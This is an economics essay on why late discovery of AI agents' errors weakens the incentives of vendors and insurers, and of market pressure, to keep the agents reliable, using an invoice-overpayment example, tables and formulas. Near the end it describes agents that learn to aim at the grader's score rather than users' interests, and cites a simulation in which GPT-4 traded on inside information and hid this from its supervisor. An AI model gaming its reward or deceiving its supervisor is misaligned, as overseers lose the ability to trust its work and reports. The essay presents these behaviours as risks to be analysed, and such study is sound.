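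Claims-made insurance gives an insurer a good reason to look for old errors. An insurer that covers a vendor from an early retroactive date becomes responsible for mistakes that the vendor's agents have already made, so it might want an independent sample of last year's payments before it agrees to a price. But it can avoid the same risk for free, without anyone looking for the errors, by setting a later retroactive date or adding an exclusion.

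Even an insurer that keeps the risk will require too little checking, because the vendor's liability cap also limits what the insurer pays. Suppose that checking a sample of the deployer's payments every month costs $24,000 a year and would catch the error in the example after one month. If the tracing costs fell in proportion, the net loss would be about $54,000 instead of $760,000. All the parties together would save $706,000, but the vendor and its insurer would save only $186,000 of that. If one deployer in ten has such an error each year, the checks would save an average of about $71,000 a year per deployer, including about $19,000 for the vendor and its insurer. Their share is less than the $24,000 cost, so the insurer would have no financial reason to require the checks, even though the total saving is almost three times the cost.

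## Whether late discovery weakens market pressure for reliable agents

Insurers may not push vendors to be careful, but customers can stop buying from careless ones. This threat works only if customers learn which vendors were careless, and if a vendor expects to lose more once they find out than it saves by being careless until then. Economists developed most of the theory between 1970 and 1983 for products such as used cars and washing machines.

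### Work that looks the same either way

*The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) showed how hidden quality can shrink a market or destroy it. In a version of its example, the values that owners place on their used cars are spread evenly between $0 and $2,000, and each car is worth 50% more to a buyer. Only the owner knows what a particular car is worth. At a price of $1,000, only owners who value their cars at less than that will sell. The average car on offer is then worth $500 to its owner and $750 to a buyer, so buyers refuse to pay $1,000. The same thing happens at every other price, so nobody trades.

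Vendors of AI agents are in a similar position if deployers cannot tell a well-tested agent from a poorly tested one. Deployers will pay for average care, so a vendor that spends more than average on testing loses money on the extra testing. The comparison is imperfect because Akerlof's sellers know exactly what they are selling, whereas a vendor may never have measured how often its agent makes latent errors. In Akerlof's example, trade recovers when both sides are equally ignorant. But a vendor could usually measure its agent's error rate, and it has less reason to do so if no customer will pay for that information.

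Guarantees and brand names are two of the remedies Akerlof lists, and both work less well the longer a defect takes to appear. Shapiro (1980), in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Rents to Reputation*, mentions a washing machine with a one-year guarantee that its buyer expects to last ten years, which leaves the maker plenty of room to cut quality. A brand name lets disappointed customers buy elsewhere next time, but only after they have discovered the problem.

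Buyers usually discover quickly that a product is bad. But some qualities are expensive to judge even after purchase, as Darby and Karni (1973) pointed out in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*. Economists now call products with such qualities credence goods. Car repairs are the usual example, because the driver can tell that the car runs again but not whether it needed the new part. Chiu and Karni (2020), in *Competitive Equilibrium Fraud in Markets for Credence-Goods*, trace the problem to the mechanic knowing more than the driver and both diagnosing the fault and selling the repair. In their mathematical model of two competing service stations, competition never eliminates all fraud. They caution that it is not a general model of such markets. Still, an AI vendor is in much the same position as the mechanic if it charges per action and its agent decides how many actions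 a job needs.

For the deployer in the invoice example, the agent was a credence good for fourteen months, because the invoices were paid, the suppliers were content and the ledger balanced. Once somebody compared the payments with the contracts, the deployer could judge the agent's work, which made the agent more like the wine.

Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter (2011), in *The Economics of Credence Goods*, tested what keeps sellers honest in such markets by having 936 people trade under sixteen sets of rules. Each buyer needed either a high-quality or a low-quality product, and only the seller knew which. Requiring sellers to supply adequate quality made the market work far better. Letting buyers recognise sellers they had dealt with before made little difference. Competition lowered prices and increased trade, but without the quality requirement, sellers still often supplied inadequate products.

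This result counts against relying on reputation, though the experiment may understate what reputation can do. Buyers saw only their own history with a seller, whereas deployers can talk to each other. The researchers also describe earlier experiments in which reputation did help when buyers could see a product's quality after purchase. The experiment also makes liability look more effective than it would be in practice, because sellers could not break the rule on quality, no one needed a lawyer to enforce it, and it had no cap or deadline.

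### What a reputation has to be worth

Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, asked when the threat of lost sales is enough by itself to make firms keep their promises. They assumed that courts enforce nothing and that every customer hears at once when a firm cheats. Even then, firms cheat if competition has driven the price down to cost, because a firm that makes no profit on its future sales loses nothing when they disappear. Customers therefore have to pay somewhat more than careful work costs, so that a firm has profit to lose by cheating.

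Shapiro (1983) reached a similar conclusion in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Returns to Reputations* for sellers who can cut quality and profit "before buyers catch on". A simple calculation based on the same idea shows how the required profit depends on the discovery lag.

Suppose careless work costs the vendor a certain amount each month and careful work costs D more. Let m be the price minus the cost of careless work. A careful vendor earns m − D every month. A careless one earns m every month, but after T months its customers discover the carelessness and, with probability q, trace it to the vendor and stop buying. If they fail to trace it, the vendor carries on as before. A dollar next month is worth d dollars today. The two plans are then worth

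careful: (m − D) / (1 − d)

careless: m × (1 − q·dᵀ) / (1 − d)

Being careful pays when the first is at least as large as the second, which means

m ≥ D / (q·dᵀ)

With d at 0.99, the vendor discounts the future by about 1% a month. If 5% of customers also leave each month for unrelated reasons, the vendor values next month's sales even less, and d falls to 0.9405. The table shows the smallest margin over the careless cost that makes care worthwhile.

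| Discovery lag | No turnover, always traced | No turnover, traced half the time | 5% turnover, always traced | 5% turnover, traced half the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.01D | 2.02D | 1.06D | 2.13D |
| 14 months | 1.15D | 2.30D | 2.36D | 4.72D |
| 24 months | 1.27D | 2.55D | 4.36D | 8.72D |

Late discovery alone weakens market pressure for reliability only modestly. A vendor that expects to keep its customers, and expects them to discover errors eventually, needs only about a quarter more margin to have reason to stay reliable when errors surface after two years than when they surface after one month. Delay weakens the pressure far more when customers come and go, because many of them will have left before the vendor's reputation suffers. Difficulty tracing errors to their source multiplies the problem.

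Suppose careful work costs the vendor in the invoice example an extra $4,000 a month, out of a $20,000 fee. With a lag of fourteen months, no turnover and certain tracing, the vendor needs a monthly margin of about $4,600 to make careful work worthwhile, which should be easy. With 5% turnover and a one in two chance of tracing, it needs about $18,900. The careless version of the service would then have to cost less than $1,100 a month to run, which few vendors that pay for computing and support staff could manage.

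### How far to trust the calculation

The first column of the table agrees with Shapiro's 1980 paper, in which the margin grows by one period's interest for every period of delay. His treatment of quality that is hard to detect is more optimistic. The calculation above assumes that an error nobody traces to the vendor stays untraced forever. Shapiro assumes that customers get another chance every period, and the margin has to be at least

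D × (1 + r / chance of detection each period)

where r is the interest rate per period. If customers have a one in 24 chance of catching a careless vendor each month, the required margin is 1.24D without turnover. Halving that chance raises it to 1.48D, whereas halving q in the first formula doubles it.

Which assumption fits better depends on why customers miss the error. If an agent keeps misreading the same supplier's price, the deployer has a new chance to notice every month. But if the deployer has already blamed the supplier, or its own price list, it may stop looking. It may also blame AI agents in general. Klein and Leffler note that when buyers cannot tell which firm made a bad product, the whole industry loses sales, and the firm responsible bears only part of the loss. This could happen often with AI agents, because an error can come from the vendor's software, the provider's model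 or the deployer's own settings.

Turnover of 5% a month is also high. It means 46% of customers leave within a year, which seems unlikely for software that runs a company's payments. At 1% a month, the margin needed for a 24-month lag is 1.62D instead of 4.36D. And turnover matters only if the vendor's carelessness is known just to the customers who suffered from it. If new customers would hear about it too, the vendor stands to lose their business as well, and the figures without turnover are more accurate. Similarly, Klein and Leffler argue that a steady inflow of customers who know nothing of a firm's past raises the price needed to keep it honest.

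The assumption that discovery ends the vendor's sales overstates the loss in many cases. Clients withdrew billions from AXA Rosenberg after it disclosed its coding error, but Fujitsu kept winning public contracts after the Horizon judgment. If half of a vendor's customers would stay because switching is too much trouble, that has the same effect as halving q.

The speed at which software companies can grow also weakens market pressure for reliable agents. A higher price gives an honest firm more to lose, but it also makes cheating more profitable for a firm that can sell a great deal before anyone notices. Klein and Leffler show that some price will keep firms honest as long as a cheating firm cannot expand too much. At 5% interest over the period before customers notice, output would have to grow more than twentyfold before no price would work. A 24-month lag with 5% monthly turnover is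 equivalent to interest of about 336% over that period, and on the same formula, growth of about 30% would then be enough. A popular AI vendor could grow that much in a quarter, though a factory might struggle to do so in two years.

Shapiro (1982), in *Consumer Information, Product Quality, and Seller Reputation*, concludes that reputation can work only imperfectly because it rewards quality after a delay. His work suggests that a minimum quality standard would partly remedy this by reducing what a firm can save by being careless, so that careful firms need a smaller margin. For example, if every vendor of payment agents had to pay for an independent monthly sample, the saving from careless work might fall from $4,000 to $2,000. The margins of $4,600 and $18,900 that the vendor needed above would then fall to about $2,300 and $9,400. Deployers who would rather have bought something cheaper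 and worse would bear the cost. Shapiro finds that the best standard excludes some products that people want to buy, because the gain to everyone who wants quality outweighs their loss.

### What a careless vendor can expect to pay

Liability could make up for a weak reputation, but delay weakens it too. Before anyone knows whether an error will surface, the amount a vendor can expect to pay for it is roughly

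loss, up to the cap × chance of discovery in time × chance of proof × chance that the vendor can pay

The net loss in the invoice example was $760,000. If errors surface at the rate assumed earlier in the discussion of time limits, customers find about 45% of them within a one-year deadline for suing and 91% within a four-year deadline. A guess is that a customer can prove its case 60% of the time and that the vendor can pay 90% of the time.

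| Terms | Expected payment | Share of the loss |
|---|---|---|
| $240,000 cap, one year to sue | $58,000 | 8% |
| $240,000 cap, four years to sue | $118,000 | 16% |
| No cap, one year to sue | $185,000 | 24% |
| No cap, four years to sue | $373,000 | 49% |

If liability were its only motive, a vendor on the first set of terms would spend at most eight cents to prevent a dollar of customer losses. In this example, removing the cap helps more than extending the deadline. Both estimates are a little high, since errors found in year four are harder to prove than those found in year one, and a vendor is less likely to be able to pay $760,000 than $240,000.

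The usual remedy for errors that often escape detection is to raise the penalty. If only 27% of errors lead to a successful claim (45% are discovered in time, and 60% of those are proved), a penalty of 3.7 times the loss, or about $2.8 million here, gives the vendor the right incentive on average. Texas's anti-fraud law, with its triple payments, works similarly. Contract law generally doesn't, because it aims only to compensate the customer.

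Higher penalties do little to a company that cannot pay them. The economist Steven Shavell analysed this as the judgment-proof problem: a firm that could cause more harm than its assets would cover ignores the excess when deciding how much to spend on prevention. Suppose a vendor is worth $1 million, and each year there is a 10% chance that a fault costs its customers $10 million. Tests costing $300,000 a year would prevent the fault. They are worth running, because the expected harm is $1 million a year. But the vendor can lose only the $1 million it owns, so its expected loss is $100,000 a year and it skips the tests. Tripling the penalty would not change this, because the vendor would already lose everything.

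Late discovery lowers the chance of detection, which calls for larger penalties, and lets losses build up until they exceed what a small vendor owns. Compulsory insurance or a minimum capital requirement would deal more directly with losses that vendors cannot cover, though insurance would make vendors more careful only if insurers set prices or conditions that reward care.

### When people cannot afford to check

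Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that all this will get worse as AI improves, because agents' abilities grow faster than people's capacity to check their work. They treat the economy as a range of tasks, each of which has to pass two tests:

cost to automate = difficulty / computing power, which must be below the human wage

cost to verify = expert's wage × feedback delay / expert's experience, which must be below the budget for checking

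More computing power pushes the cost of using an agent towards zero for every task. The cost of checking the agent's work depends on human time and on how long it takes to learn whether the work was right. Catalini and colleagues use the term "Runaway Risk Zone" for tasks where using an agent is cheap but checking its work costs more than anyone will pay.

The second formula includes delay because the person who approves a piece of work stays responsible for it until the outcome is clear. On this view, an expert's fee covers that period of responsibility as well as the hours spent reading. The cost of approval rises in proportion to the delay. If approving a task costs $10 when mistakes show up within a week, it costs about $610 when they take fourteen months.

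Experience reduces the cost of checking, since a seasoned accountant can spot a bad entry before its consequences appear. But accountants gain experience partly by doing the routine work that agents now take over. Catalini and colleagues expect the supply of good checkers to shrink unless firms pay for the practice that workers no longer get on the job. Experts' wages may also rise faster than the speed at which they check work, making the best checkers too expensive for most tasks.

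The researchers then explain why firms use agents in the risky zone anyway. Each deployer chooses how much to spend on checking but bears only part of the loss from errors. If it bears 30%, it stops checking when another dollar would still prevent $3.33 in total losses. Its efforts also produce tools and legal precedents that its competitors can use for free. Buyers cannot distinguish checked work from unchecked work, so cheaper unchecked work drives out the rest. The researchers call the result a "lemons market for agentic labor", after Akerlof.

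One prediction is that liability will change what vendors sell. If the law makes failures expensive, vendors will stop competing on automation, which anyone can buy, and will sell guaranteed outcomes, competing on their ability to insure them. This would favour companies with large balance sheets and good records of past mistakes, so a few of them could come to dominate. ElevenLabs' insured voice agents are an early sign of this change, as is the suggestion that vendors sell paid invoices instead of software. But the standard contracts of 2026 mostly limit vendors' responsibility, capping liability at twelve months of fees and warning that outputs may be wrong.

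### Where the argument about checking falls short

The invoice example fits this theory badly. Anyone could have checked each payment on the day it was made by comparing the invoice with the supplier's contract, yet the error went unnoticed for fourteen months. Checking a sample every month would have cost the deployer about $24,000 a year, a small fraction of what the error cost. Nobody did this because nobody felt responsible for it or knew that anything was wrong. The theory better suits tasks whose results take a long time to appear, such as setting a reserve for future insurance claims. For ordinary records, the discovery lag depends mostly on who checks them and when.

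Catalini and colleagues also go too far in counting unverified work as adding nothing to output. An unchecked payment of the right amount still settles the bill, and a deployer whose agent pays 98% of its invoices correctly gets value from that work even without knowing which payments were correct.

The paper presents a theory but no data. It takes wages, checking budgets and the growth of computing power as given, and leaves the full mathematics of its extensions, including the market for verification, to a later version. If checking becomes as scarce as the researchers expect, its price should rise, and more people and companies should offer it. The paper allows for this by recommending investment in verification tools, but does not estimate how soon they would be available.

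Its conclusion about incentives holds despite these objections. A deployer that bears 30% of the loss checks too little, whether the checks cost $24,000 or $24 million. Wells Fargo also checked too little, rejecting borrowers without an independent review, because most of the harm fell on other people.

### Training on quick judgements

Late discovery also affects how AI developers train agents. Much of this training is reinforcement learning, in which a person or a program grades the model's attempts and high-scoring behaviour becomes more common. The grades usually arrive within seconds or minutes, so an overpayment that surfaces fourteen months later cannot lower them. If a careful answer and a plausible one look equally good to the grader, training does not favour the careful one, and it favours the plausible one if that takes fewer steps.

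A model could also learn to aim at the grade instead of at what its users want. Such an agent would do its best work on whatever somebody checks promptly, but a deployer that discovers errors late needs it to be reliable on work that goes unchecked for a long time.

Catalini and colleagues describe the same danger in economic terms. When people stop checking a type of work, an agent that pursues measurable results has nothing to restrain it from neglecting the results nobody measures. As an early example they cite a 2023 simulation in which GPT-4, acting as a stock trader, traded on inside information and then hid the reason from its supervisor. They treat alignment, meaning how closely an agent's behaviour matches what people want, as something that decays without upkeep. In their formula, the long-run level is

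oversight / (oversight + sensitivity × gap)

where the gap measures how far agents' abilities exceed people's capacity to check them. With the sensitivity set at 1 and a gap of 0.4, an oversight level of 0.1 gives an alignment of 20%, and an oversight level of 0.5 gives 56%. Nobody has measured these quantities in a real company, so the formula is best read as a claim about direction. Less oversight and a wider gap both make things worse.

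Customers could supply some of the missing feedback by reporting old errors, which the vendor can add to its tests and its next round of training. But by April 2026, the vendor in the invoice example may have changed models more than once since the first overpayment. The correction would then apply to a newer model, and would help only if that model has the same weakness.

### Whether buyers pay for reliability they can see

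If the problem is that buyers can't see how reliable a model is, publishing test results should help. A tester can measure, for example, how often a model guesses when it does not know the answer. Buyers could then see a difference between models that might otherwise take months to show up in their own records.

It is harder to find out whether buyers respond to such figures. A proper test would compare the prices or sales of otherwise similar models before and after the figures were published. But models usually differ in several ways, and a company might sensibly choose one that guesses more often if it also has broader knowledge.

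Some invented figures show how a buyer could choose the wrong agent. Suppose one agent can handle 80 of every 100 invoices. Of the other 20, it guesses wrongly on 12 and passes 8 to staff. A second agent can handle only 40, but of the other 60 it guesses wrongly on just 3 and passes 57 to staff. If each referral costs $5 in staff time and each wrong payment costs $500, the first agent costs the deployer about $6,000 per hundred invoices and the second about $1,800.

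The deployer sees the referrals immediately and the wrong payments much later. In the first year, the visible cost per hundred invoices is $40 for the first agent, which guesses, and $285 for the second, which is more cautious. A finance manager who judges by the first year will pick the first agent, and the second agent's vendor will hear complaints that its product asks too many questions. The discovery lag may therefore weaken the reward for reliability and even lead customers to punish a vendor for it.

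A published score counteracts this only if it measures errors that matter to the buyer. A test of factual knowledge may not measure these, because an agent that admits it doesn't know a fact may still confidently misread a discount clause. A score for undetected payment errors would be more useful to the deployer, but someone would have to compile it from real ledgers long after the errors occurred.

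### Reasons to expect customers to notice anyway

Large companies do check what they buy. A monthly sample costs about $24,000 a year for a company of any size, because the number of invoices in the sample hardly depends on the total. The error in the example costs a deployer that handles $60 million of invoices about $1.2 million a year before refunds. If one deployer in ten has such an error, the sample is worth up to $120,000 a year to a deployer of that size. A company a tenth of that size would save at most $12,000, which is less than the sample costs, so it would be rational to skip it.

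Experts protect themselves in other credence markets too. Chiu and Karni mention a study of the Swiss canton of Ticino, where the general population had a third more operations than doctors and their relatives. Small deployers could end up like the general population. They benefit from large companies' audits when both use the same version of the agent and the vendor has to fix it for everybody, but not when the vendor gives a large customer its own settings or a private refund.

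Selling to many customers also shortens the lag that matters to the vendor. If each customer would take 24 months on average to find a fault, and they search independently, the first of 50 customers will find it after about two weeks on average. If the vendor expects that customer to tell the others, its lag is much closer to the top row of the table than the bottom. This is probably the strongest reason to think that reputation will push vendors to make popular agents reliable. But customers have to recognise the fault as the vendor's and be free to talk about it, so a settlement that requires silence does more harm than the amount paid suggests.

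Public tests can also expose errors sooner than ordinary use would. DELEGATE-52 revealed damage that an office might take months to accumulate. Vendors can prepare for a well-known test without making their agents more reliable in general, but a test on new documents would at least expose a careless vendor before its customers found the errors.

AI itself may make the biggest difference, by making it cheap to recheck old work. If the average invoice in the example is for $5,000, the agent paid 14,000 invoices in fourteen months. A second AI system could recheck them all for $7,000, about 1% of the net loss, at the 50 cents a file assumed for the Texas approvals.

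Catalini and colleagues regard AI checking AI as a trap, because similar systems tend to make the same mistakes and their agreement creates false confidence. Suppose the checker misses 10% of ordinary errors and every error that comes from a weakness it shares with the agent. If half the errors come from shared weaknesses, it misses 55% in total. That is a serious limitation, but finding 45% of the errors for $7,000 is still a bargain. Catalini and colleagues assume that shared mistakes make checking much less effective, but they do not measure the effect. A deployer can reduce it by using a checker from a different developer and giving it the original contracts instead of the agent's notes.

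Even late rechecking can influence the vendor. In the table, raising the chance of tracing from 50% to 90% cuts the required margin from 2.55D to 1.41D for a vendor without turnover, even if the lag stays at 24 months. A vendor that expects a much better AI system to read its logs in 2028 therefore has a reason to be careful in 2026, provided the logs still exist and the deadline for suing has not passed. It also has a reason to keep fewer logs, unless deployers keep their own copies.
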